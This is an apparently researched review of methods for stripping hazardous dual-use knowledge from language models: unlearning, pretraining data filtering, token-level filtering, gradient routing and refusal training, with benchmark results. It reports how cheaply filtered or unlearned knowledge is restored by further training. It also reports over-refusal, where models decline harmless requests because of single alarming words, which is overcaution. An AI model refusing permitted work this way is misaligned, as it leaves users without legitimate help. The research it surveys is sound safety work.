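The overall score weights each concept by its number of questions. After RMU, Llama scored 0.52 for helpfulness and 0.21 for harmfulness, so its contextual separation was 0.52 − 0.21 = 0.31. A perfect model would score 1. A model would score about 0 if it helped equally with harmless and harmful requests, or if it answered every question with gibberish, so the helpfulness and harmfulness scores need to be read separately.

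| Llama 3.1 8B | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Contextual separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| After learning both halves | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| Unlearning with gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Unlearning with SimNPO | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Unlearning with UNDIAL | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Unlearning with RMU | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Refusal training | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
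| Learning the harmless half only | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

RMU was the best unlearning method on Llama, but it scored only half as high as a model that was never trained on the harmful half. That model resembles one whose developer filtered out the harmful texts, and the effects of filtering also tend to last longer than those of unlearning. The comparison shows that a model of this size can learn to answer the harmless questions well without giving harmful answers to the others. However, none of the methods could return Llama to that state after it had learned both halves.

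RMU didn't bring harmfulness back to its original level, either. The original Llama scored 0.08, and it scored 0.21 after learning the harmful texts and then unlearning them with RMU. Its contextual separation was higher than the original's only because it answered the harmless questions better, having just been trained on them. Gradient ascent brought harmfulness back down to 0.08 but left the model less helpful than the original. On the three Qwen models, gradient ascent reduced helpfulness to between 0.08 and 0.13, so the harmless uses were mostly lost too.

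Simple refusal training did better than every unlearning method. Kale and Harris trained the original model on the harmless texts and all the harmful requests, each request paired with a brief refusal. This gave a contextual separation of 0.43 on Llama and 0.34 on the smallest Qwen model, where RMU scored 0.26. They don't present it as a recommendation. The test questions closely resembled the requests the model had practised refusing, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model still has the knowledge. The model was also a little less helpful than with RMU, probably because it refused some harmless questions.

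### Does size help, and does the method matter?

RMU worked better on larger models. Its contextual separation rose from 0.26 on the smallest Qwen model to 0.37 on the middle one and 0.53 on the largest. Some of this improvement did not come from unlearning, since the original models also improved with size, from 0.22 to 0.27 and 0.38. But RMU's lead over the original models grew too, from 0.04 to 0.15. SimNPO stopped improving at 0.41.

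The trend is encouraging, but it comes from three models in one family. Kale and Harris didn't train a large Qwen model on only the harmless half, so their results don't show whether the best achievable score also rose with model size. If it did, RMU might be no closer to it.

How well unlearning separated a concept's harmful uses from its harmless ones depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. On the smallest Qwen model, robotics and surveillance were among the three worst concepts for all four methods. On Llama, encryption, social engineering and telecommunications were the three best for all four. But automation was among the best concepts on Qwen for three methods and among the worst on Llama for all four, so a developer can't assume that a concept that separates cleanly in one model will do so in another.

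### How far the benchmark reaches

The harms in ConceptGuard are moderate ones such as fraud and disinformation. Kale and Harris excluded concepts that are malicious in themselves, such as bioterrorism, so the results don't directly cover catastrophic hazards.

They also warn that GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, and the two models have different styles. An unlearning method could appear to distinguish between two uses of a concept when it had only suppressed GPT-3.5's style. If so, the scores, which are already modest, would overstate how well the method separates the two uses.

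Because the test questions derive from the training texts, the benchmark partly measures memory of those texts. The scores also depend on the judge, whose agreement with two human annotators was mediocre at first (0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and rose to 0.72 after the researchers rewrote its instructions. The paper describes averages over three runs in one place and a single run in another, so it is hard to know how seriously to take a small gap like the one between 0.24 and 0.31. This matters less for the larger gap between 0.31 and 0.62.

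Another limitation is that the models had learned the harmful texts shortly before unlearning them. Knowledge from pretraining is spread over many more documents and more closely entangled with other knowledge, so it would probably be harder to separate.

The pairs may also be easier than they look, because the two questions in a pair often need different knowledge. Someone can learn to recognise a fake news story without learning to write a convincing one. The hard cases are those where the harm depends on who is asking, as with the ending of the detective novel. A locksmith and a burglar who ask how a particular lock opens need the same answer. Kale and Harris acknowledge that their harmless texts lean towards defence and education.

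### A claim to have solved the problem

In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) says that existing methods do so much collateral damage because nothing stops their changes from affecting activations that harmless uses need. Ronchetti proposes identifying those activations and making it impossible for the changes to affect them.

The idea is easier to picture on a map. If harmless questions only ever move a point east or west, then a change that responds only to its north–south position can't affect them. A layer's activations have thousands of directions instead of two, but the same reasoning works. Ronchetti passes harmless questions from ConceptGuard through the model and finds the few directions that account for 95% of the activity they produce. If the columns of a matrix *V* hold those directions, then

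*P* = *I* − *VVᵀ*

where *I* is the matrix that leaves everything as it is. *P* deletes whatever lies along the protected directions and keeps the rest. The method then trains an adjustment to the weights, Δ*W*, but applies it only after *P*. For any activation *h* that lies entirely within the protected directions, *Ph* = 0, so Δ*WPh* = 0 and the layer's output doesn't change.

Protecting the harmless questions still left room for unlearning, because the protected directions took up only about 8% of the total on average in the layers Ronchetti chose. Ronchetti then trained the adjustment using gradient ascent on hazardous cybersecurity text from WMDP.

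The mathematics is correct, but the guarantee covers only activity that resembles what the sampled harmless questions produced, at the layers being changed, and even there it leaves out the last 5%. Only experiments can show whether this protects useful knowledge. The table gives Ronchetti's results, in per cent, for four models before and after unlearning. The first column is calculated from the paper's separation scores.

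| Model | Harmful requests answered | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

Qwen became much more likely to refuse harmful requests but kept nearly all of its hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Gemma showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Only Granite lost much of the hazardous knowledge, and it also lost most of its general knowledge. Ronchetti reports that in every setting where the hazardous knowledge score fell substantially, the general knowledge score did too.

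The method seems mostly to strengthen refusals that a model already makes. SmolLM3 hardly ever refused anything before unlearning, and it didn't start afterwards. The training text was all about cybersecurity, but most of the test requests were about other subjects, so a model that refuses more of them has probably become more cautious in general. Ronchetti similarly concedes that the method mainly steers models towards refusing and doesn't erase the underlying facts.

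The abstract nonetheless describes the method as achieving strong separation without harming harmless competence. That claim depends largely on Ronchetti's measure of harmless use, which is how often the model complies with harmless requests, regardless of whether its answers are any good. All four models already complied at least 99.6% of the time before unlearning, and Granite still complied with 99.8% of the requests afterwards, even though its general knowledge had collapsed. A high compliance rate is therefore poor evidence that harmless knowledge survived.

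Ronchetti's separation score has the same weakness, because it subtracts one compliance rate from another. Qwen's 0.96 therefore isn't comparable with RMU's 0.31 in ConceptGuard. Qwen already scored 0.77 before Ronchetti changed anything.

The paper also compares the method on Qwen with the same training without the protected directions. The protected version answered 1.5% of harmful requests and the unprotected one 4.2%, while the paper reports no change in compliance with harmless requests for either. This leaves little evidence that the protection is what spares the harmless uses. (The same comparison gives 17.9% for the original model, although the main results imply 22.5%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

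The data also don't support the claim that the unlearning is durable. Ronchetti trained the unlearned Qwen model further, and its WMDP score didn't recover. But the score had fallen by only about 1.2 points, or roughly 24 of 1,987 questions, so there was hardly anything to recover.

The method may still be a useful way to make a cautious model more cautious with few resources. Ronchetti didn't test it against RMU or any other published unlearning method, so the paper can't show that it is better at removing harmful uses while keeping harmless ones. In 2024, RMU lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score by nearly 16 points and its MMLU score by only one, but Zephyr is a different model, and RMU also badly damaged its performance on ordinary computer security.

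Ronchetti says standard methods struggle to suppress hazardous answers without harming closely related expertise, and cites the benchmarks ConceptGuard, BLUR and *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) as confirmation. *PreUnlearn* audits the likely damage to other knowledge before a developer unlearns anything. The results for Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning are also consistent with this difficulty.

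### Harmful knowledge that isn't in one place

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, are more optimistic about unlearning, though they also identify where it fails. They trained two models to unlearn answers to 100 harmful requests, and the models also became much less likely to answer 100 others that the training hadn't covered. They call this a *ripple effect*. They found that harmful answers on quite different subjects produce similar activations and often share phrases and steps, so suppressing some of them suppresses others.

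Because of the ripple effect, a developer trying to remove a single combination doesn't have to list every harmful text, but the change also spreads well beyond its target. Zhang and colleagues checked for damage with 100 harmless questions related to the unlearned material, such as how a city's water supply works. After unlearning with their own method, Llama 3.1 8B still gave useful answers to 97% of these questions and Mistral 7B to 99%.

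Their result is much better than those in ConceptGuard, but another of their tests makes it look less secure. The same Llama model refused 29.6% of 250 harmless questions designed to resemble harmful ones, compared with 4.0% without the safety training. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.8% to 7.2%. These refusals show that the model had become worse at telling harmless questions from similar-looking harmful ones. They don't show that the knowledge had gone, because the method also trains the model to refuse.

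The method worked least well on harmful knowledge that Zhang and colleagues call *dispersed*. There are countless ways to write a misleading article about a historical atrocity, for example, and removing any particular set of facts wouldn't prevent all of them. A step-by-step procedure is easier to remove because it is fairly well defined, and a model that can't produce the steps can't produce the procedure. The method also worked poorly where the harm depended on context. Building a sprayer for chemicals might be ordinary or very dangerous, depending on what the builder intends.

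This part of the evidence is thin. It comes from reviewing the failures afterwards and from testing one model with 15 questions in each of 16 risk categories. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it applies to many dangerous combinations, because their parts are scattered across ordinary textbooks and whether combining them is harmful can depend on the person's purpose.

All the methods here need examples of the harmful text, except deep unlearning, which works on the supporting facts. Examples of propaganda like the misleading article are easy to find, but a dangerous combination may not appear in any document. The developer would then have to write it down first, in enough different versions for the model to learn what to forget. Li and colleagues avoided writing anything so sensitive by collecting material that was only close to the hazard, and their models lost knowledge of introductory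 virology.

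## Can filtering training data remove a hazard and keep the science around it?

The model that did best in ConceptGuard was never trained on the harmful texts. Data filtering aims to produce such a model by removing harmful texts from the entire training set. The main drawback is cost, because changing the filter requires training a new model.

Developers already filter hazardous material out of training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, which mentions removing harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Companies rarely explain exactly what they removed or how well it worked, so most of the detailed evidence comes from fairly small models that researchers trained to study filtering.

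### How a filter works

The developer first collects examples of text to remove and text to keep. A program called a classifier learns from these examples to score how likely any document is to be hazardous. The developer then chooses a threshold, drops every document that scores above it and trains the language model on the rest.

Two numbers describe the filter's mistakes:

precision = hazardous documents removed / all documents removed

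recall = hazardous documents removed / all hazardous documents

A filter with low recall leaves hazardous text in the training data, while one with low precision removes harmless text. Lowering the filter's threshold for removing text improves recall but usually lowers precision.

High precision is difficult when hazards are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 documents in a million are hazardous, and that a filter catches 98% of them while wrongly removing 1% of the harmless ones. It removes 980 hazardous documents and 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of removed documents that are hazardous, is about 9%. Losing 1% of the harmless text hardly matters if the mistakes are spread evenly across all subjects, but a filter for dangerous virology will make many of its mistakes on ordinary virology. If the collection has 20,000 harmless virology documents and all the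 mistakes are among them, the filter removes about half of them.

### When no document contains the hazard

A filter can only remove a hazard that someone has written down. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that many hazards aren't like this. A model learns patterns across many documents that no single document states, which they call *latent* information. Their example is a high-school chemistry course, from which it is possible to derive formulas for toxic molecules. The lessons are innocuous, and removing all of them would be far too broad. (They add that a formula alone isn't enough to make a molecule.)

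They also describe someone who already knows most of a dangerous procedure and asks a model about a single chemical reaction. The answer is harmless on its own, and a filter that keeps ordinary chemistry will keep it.

Another of their examples is CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which excluded unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw something that closely resembles him, because the training data include people's own photographs from places like Disney World. This is a weaker case than the chemistry course. A filter with better recall could have removed Mickey from the data, but even perfect recall wouldn't help with a formula that no document contains.

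The chemistry example shows that a conclusion can follow from harmless text, but not that a model will reach it. In the experiments on joining facts, that depended heavily on the model and on whether it could write out its reasoning. The practical question is how much of a missing subject a model can rebuild from the remaining text. Most filtering experiments were designed to answer other questions, but some of their results help answer this one.

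### Removing papers related to biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filter targeted the biology covered by the WMDP benchmark, which is a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

The filter marks any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on the target subjects. The broad version removes every marked document. A narrower version passes the marked documents to a classifier and keeps those it scores as harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

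On labelled test documents, the word list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%. Its precision on the real training data was probably much lower, because more than a third of the test documents were about the target subjects, a far higher share than in ordinary web text. The list alone removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, while a version that removed only documents with a classifier score above 0.5 removed 0.9%. If those scores were roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents the list removed were harmless.

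The narrower filter also mistakenly removed a news article about oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia page about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid, a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering, and Wikipedia's page on antibiotics that work better in combination. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their filters probably have high false-positive rates, but consider this an engineering problem that better classifiers can solve.

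The table shows their results as percentages. The narrower filter here used only the word list for most of the training and added the classifier for the final stage.

| | No filter | Broad filter | Narrower filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard proxy, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazard proxy, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

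Random guessing gets about 25% on both hazard tests. The broad filter reduced the model's score to chance when the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. On the multiple-choice test, it removed only about 42% of the model's lead over guessing.

Some of the remaining score may reflect skill at taking tests. O'Brien and colleagues had discarded 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question text, but subtler clues could remain. They also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, expecting the models' scores to fall, but the scores often rose. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit clues in the tests.

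The models might also have worked out some answers from permitted biology, as the chemistry example suggests. These tests can't rule this out, although the models had little opportunity to do it because they had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

General knowledge survived filtering well, but the evidence is weaker for the science closest to the hazard. O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology with high-school and college questions, leaving out virology because it overlaps too much with WMDP. That was reasonable, but RMU badly damaged introductory virology, and the results don't show whether filtering spared it.

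### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on papers about the target subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does, because the suppressed knowledge was still in the model's weights. The same training didn't change the filtered models' scores on the hazard tests, because they had never learned that knowledge and would have to get it from new text.

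This protection is still cheap to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these retraining runs costs about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining suitable text to be the larger obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. That obstacle would be much smaller for a dangerous combination, because the missing part might be in an ordinary textbook.

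Filtering also did not stop the models from using documents supplied with a question. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the abstract containing each answer. The filtered models did well, as Shumailov and colleagues' tiger example would predict. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

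O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the document without the model. They also suggest that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could make use of this weakness by storing dual-use knowledge in a separate database and letting the model draw on it only for trusted users.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Their filter, which targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lowered a model's WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the model's margin over random guessing fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, harmless chemistry and biology, code or prose.

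Even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the hazardous material, so the experiment can't show how well the filter would work on a model with more. Chen and colleagues also found that filtering too aggressively mainly made the model worse at ordinary chemistry and biology, and they consider it an open question how precisely a developer can target dual-use information.

A filter can do well in testing and still fail to remove hazardous knowledge. The classifier that scored highest on test documents relied on a much larger language model and needed too much compute to run on everything, so the researchers used it to recheck documents that a less demanding classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained with no filtering. The researchers suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, differed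 too much from real web pages.

In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien welcomed Anthropic's results as broadly similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*, but found both hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents is imprecise. A long biography of a surgeon might contain one paragraph on how to treat an infection, and a document filter must either keep that paragraph or remove the whole biography. Even short passages can teach a model a surprising amount. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from English training documents that occasionally quoted a little of it.

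In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens in the training data to try to remove medical knowledge and keep biology. They used medicine as a harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge because their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, contain too little knowledge of real hazards for a test to detect any change.

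Their classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, since "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security. They tried two ways of filtering. One leaves the medical tokens visible but never trains the model to predict them. The other doesn't train the model to predict them either, and replaces them with a blank marker so the model can't learn their meaning from the surrounding text.

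In tests on models with 521 million parameters, token filtering removed less biology knowledge than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge. The largest models with filtered tokens scored near chance on two medical exams. Their written answers to common health questions were at least ten times less correct by the researchers' measure, and one answer called bone cysts a type of bacteria. Biology scores fell slightly, but scores in other subjects did not.

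Rathi and Radford express the effect on medicine as a *compute slowdown*. They measure the filtered model's prediction loss on medical text, then estimate how many times less computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold when they replaced medical tokens with the marker. If the filtered model cost $7 million to train, it would be about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model that cost $233,000 with document filtering, or $1,000 with token filtering.

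The slowdown can also be expressed as a model size. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so training compute grows roughly with the square of the parameter count. By that rule, a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to one with about 20 million. Their smallest model had 61 million, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending a trend beyond the models they measured, though the gap between the two methods is still very large.

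When the researchers trained their largest models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model, the one with replaced tokens needed 13 times as much text as a model that had unlearned medicine with RMU, so a 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't mean that restoring the knowledge takes 7,000 times as much work. The model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much text as the RMU model. That is a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering, although they compared it with different safeguards on a different subject.

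Token filtering also needs accurate labels. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and when Rathi and Radford added more errors, filtering quickly became less effective. Lowering the filtering threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but the model also loses more of its other knowledge.

Token filtering is attractive for removing a dangerous combination because it can cut part of a document and keep the rest. If a textbook chapter describes two harmless processes and one sentence explains how to join them, a good enough filter could remove only that sentence. But if the chapter doesn't state the connection and readers have to infer it, the filter has nothing to remove.

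### How much can a model learn from neighbouring subjects?

Biological models allow a clearer test of this question. A protein language model trains on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, as an ordinary language model trains on words. Databases record which organism each protein comes from, so researchers can remove a group of proteins far more reliably than a classifier can filter web pages.

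Some developers already remove viral data from their training sets. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the genome model Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins. But Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards of any kind for only 1.4% of biological models that aren't large language models.

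Researchers have questioned how much Evo 2's filter achieved. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), reports that Evo 2's internal activations could be used to predict properties of viruses about as well as those of ESM2-650M, an unfiltered model. But the two are different models, so the comparison doesn't show how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. The predictions were also too weak for reliable misuse. Scale AI, writing about the same study, says the missing capability can be restored in less than an hour on a single high-end chip.

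Maiwald and colleagues made the missing comparison using a different family of models. They trained ESM-2 protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. One test measured how well a model predicted the effects of mutations by comparing its ranking of them with laboratory results. A perfect match scores 1, and no relationship scores 0.

As the unfiltered model grew from the smallest size to the largest, its score on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The filtered model's score rose by 0.071, or 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered model improved 99% as much as the unfiltered model.

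The 36% measures how fast the filtered model improved, not how much of its knowledge of viruses it kept. Although its training data contained no viral proteins, the model still got better at predicting them as it grew, about a third as fast as a model that had trained on them. It must have learned this from the proteins of other organisms, which follow the same chemistry. This is probably the most direct evidence for Bogen and colleagues' objection, since the model learned part of the removed subject from a neighbouring one.

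The size of that part is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%, and Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once. This filter also left in non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, so some of the improvement may have come from near copies. The damage varied by virus family. Six tests on retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered models performed best, account for more than half of the average loss across 31 viral tests, while the filter made almost no difference for some other families.

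In another result, which is harder to attribute to near copies, harmless data recovered a good part of what the filter had taken away. Maiwald and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter model whose filter had removed near copies as well, and trained it on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The model may mainly have learned to make better use of what it already knew. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead.

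When Maiwald and colleagues removed some viral families from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, its ability to fill in missing parts of a sequence fell mainly for those families. This suggests the model relied on examples from each family and couldn't easily make up for missing ones with examples from other families.

Maiwald and colleagues found that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the missing subject as the models grew, and Rathi and Radford found the same. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in models capable enough to learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and none of these tests measured how well a strong reasoning model can derive a missing subject by reasoning at length.

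The protein filter was no more durable than the others. Training on the removed families restored nearly all the lost performance, and even the most expensive case cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. That figure leaves out the cost of finding the sequences, but most of them are public. The computing cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

### Putting the knowledge where it can be removed

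A developer can let the model learn from hazardous text but confine what it learns from that text to a small set of parameters. Maiwald and colleagues describe this as an alternative to filtering and credit it to Cloud and colleagues (2024), Shilov and colleagues (2025) and Roland and colleagues (2026). In the version called *gradient routing*, text labeled hazardous changes only the parameters set aside for it. After training, the developer deletes those parameters and releases the rest of the model.

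One training run then produces two models, a complete one for vetted researchers and a reduced one for everyone else, much as Li and colleagues recommended for unlearning. A developer who filters the training data would have to train a second model or add the missing material later to offer the same choice.

This approach may also work better than filtering when labels are imperfect. Rathi and Radford explain that the model can, in principle, use what it learns about a subject to recognise examples that the labels missed. A filter can't do this, so any examples it misses stay in the training data.

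But the developer still has to label text as hazardous, and harmless textbook chapters would get no such label. Their contents would go into the main parameters, which remain after the special parameters are deleted. If the model can combine those contents into hazardous knowledge itself, the deletion won't prevent it.

### A subject and a combination are different targets

These filters all removed a subject, whether medicine, viral proteins or research related to biological weapons. The researchers counted a filter as successful if the model became worse at that subject and stayed good at others. None of them tested whether a model could keep two pieces of knowledge and lose only the ability to combine them.

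The word list in *Deep Ignorance* flags any document that contains at least two of its 6,178 terms, whether or not there is a dangerous connection between them. A harmless document about a vaccine can easily contain two of these terms.

Some researchers have found that removing toxic text from the training data doesn't reliably make a model better behaved. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their filtering succeeded because it targeted precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. This also suggests that a dangerous combination would be harder to filter, because its parts could be in thousands of textbooks, lecture notes and encyclopaedia articles.

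The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that nobody can identify in advance which biological data points to remove to prevent risky predictions while still allowing related beneficial ones. The main option is to exclude "large swaths of data".

A developer can block a dangerous combination by filtering one of its parts completely out of the training data. This sacrifices a harmless part, as deep unlearning does. The loss would probably last longer than after unlearning, but the protein results suggest the model might still learn some of the missing part from related subjects.

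The developer could instead remove only the text that joins the parts. Karmim and colleagues' experiment gives this a little support, because small models almost never silently joined facts about a person unless the training text had already joined some for them. This filtering would be much less effective for a model that writes out its reasoning, because it can make the connection itself. It would also remove a lot of safety advice, since most text that mentions bleach and ammonia together probably warns against mixing them.

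## Can a model be taught to refuse the combination and still discuss the parts?

A model can be trained to explain why nobody should mix bleach with ammonia and to refuse only when someone wants to make the toxic gas. Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge of the parts in its weights, along with everything else that depends on that knowledge.

A model can be taught to do this because it refuses in response to a request, so a refusal rule can cover a combination that no document states. In ConceptGuard, even simple refusal training separated harmful uses from harmless ones better than every unlearning method tested.

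### A rule that depends on two things at once

Food allergies offer a safe example of such a rule. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of food and asked whether it was suitable for someone with a peanut allergy. Suppose a model has to answer similar questions about peanuts and milk for two guests, one allergic to peanuts and the other to milk. It should object to peanuts for the first guest and milk for the second, and approve the other two pairings.

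A model can't get all four right by adding up how worrying each word is. Let *p* and *m* be the scores for peanuts and milk, *P* and *M* the scores for the two allergies, and *t* the total above which the model objects. The right answers require

*p* + *P* > *t* and *m* + *M* > *t*

*p* + *M* < *t* and *m* + *P* < *t*

The first line implies that the four scores add up to more than 2*t*, and the second implies that they add up to less than 2*t*. No scores can satisfy both lines, so the model has to learn which food goes with which allergy.

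A neural network can learn to refuse a combination and still discuss its parts, because its layers can do more than add up a score for each part. But training may instead produce a cruder rule that fits the examples just as well. If the training data mentions part A only in harmful requests, a model that refuses every mention of A makes no mistakes in training, but it will later refuse a student who asks about A for an essay. To prevent this, the developer has to add harmless requests about each part, with helpful answers, to the training data.

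The harmful examples also need careful wording. *Compositional Unalignment* instructs the teacher model that a question is wrong if it contains words like "undetected" or "sabotage", because those words reveal the harm without the picture. A model trained on such questions could learn to react to the words and ignore the picture.

*Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) addresses the opposite mistake of seeing harm in anything sensitive. Under its instructions for preparing training material, a sensitive topic, a private-looking place or an ambiguous euphemism is not in itself evidence of harmful intent. When a harmful reading is only plausible, the material must also keep the innocent reading and make any restriction conditional. A developer would want a similar rule for a dangerous combination.

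### When the model reacts to the word

In practice, models often learn a cruder rule and refuse partly because of single words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested this in *Which Words a Model Fears* by taking harmless requests that models had refused and replacing one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points.

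Adding a word could have an even larger effect. The researchers added an unrelated, alarming word to 20 harmless requests that one model, Qwen3.5 4B, almost never refused. Refusals rose by 37 points more than they did with a neutral word. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted.

The largest of the eight models has 27 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may be less sensitive. Still, Qwen was most sensitive to sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crimes, while the parts of a dangerous combination usually have ordinary technical names. A model that relies on vocabulary could refuse a history student who mentions a bomb, yet answer a hazardous question worded entirely in textbook terms.

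### How often do models refuse harmless requests?

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Early tests for it used questions such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Zhang and colleagues recount that XSTest (2024) used requests written by hand, and OR-Bench (2024) expanded the idea to 80,000. Both also include harmful requests, to catch models that avoid over-refusal by answering everything.

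By 2026, published rates were very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests on harmless requests about sensitive subjects and on harmful requests, covering 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested the models without a system prompt (standing instructions that a model reads before the conversation) and with the one from the Claude.ai website. The table gives the results in per cent.

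| Model | Harmless requests refused: no system prompt | Harmless requests refused: Claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely: no system prompt | Harmful requests handled safely: Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0 | 0.34 | 94.67 | 99.53 |
| Opus 5 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 96.34 | 98.54 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 1.54 | 96.67 | 99.20 |
| Fable 5 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 96.94 | 99.54 |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests but did worst on the harmful ones. It tended to decline the explicit request and then give closely related practical details. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the answers it counted as failures discouraged the activity. With the system prompt, Fable 5.1 handled 99.53% of harmful requests safely and refused only 0.34% of harmless ones, which is a good tradeoff for a change that needs no retraining.

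OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how safely models handle harmful requests against how helpful they are on legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra did better on both than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5.

These results suggest that the leading models have largely stopped refusing whole subjects just because they sound sensitive. The results are weaker evidence about combinations, because Anthropic chose its harmless requests by subject. A refusal rate near zero therefore doesn't show whether a model that refuses A with B will still discuss A with something harmless. Anthropic also ran the tests without the separate classifiers that screen conversations on its public services, which have blocked far more.

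### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training has traditionally taught models to judge whether the user means harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works badly when the user's intention is unclear. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same technical information about fireworks. It refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious and answered the other in full.

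Their alternative, *safe completion*, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5, focuses on the safety of the model's answer. In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples to consult a written safety policy in its reasoning. It then answers in full, gives only general guidance, or declines with a reason and a safer suggestion.

In the second stage, the model writes its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. One score, *s*, measures how well the answer follows the safety policy, and another, *h*, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

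*r* = *h* × *s*

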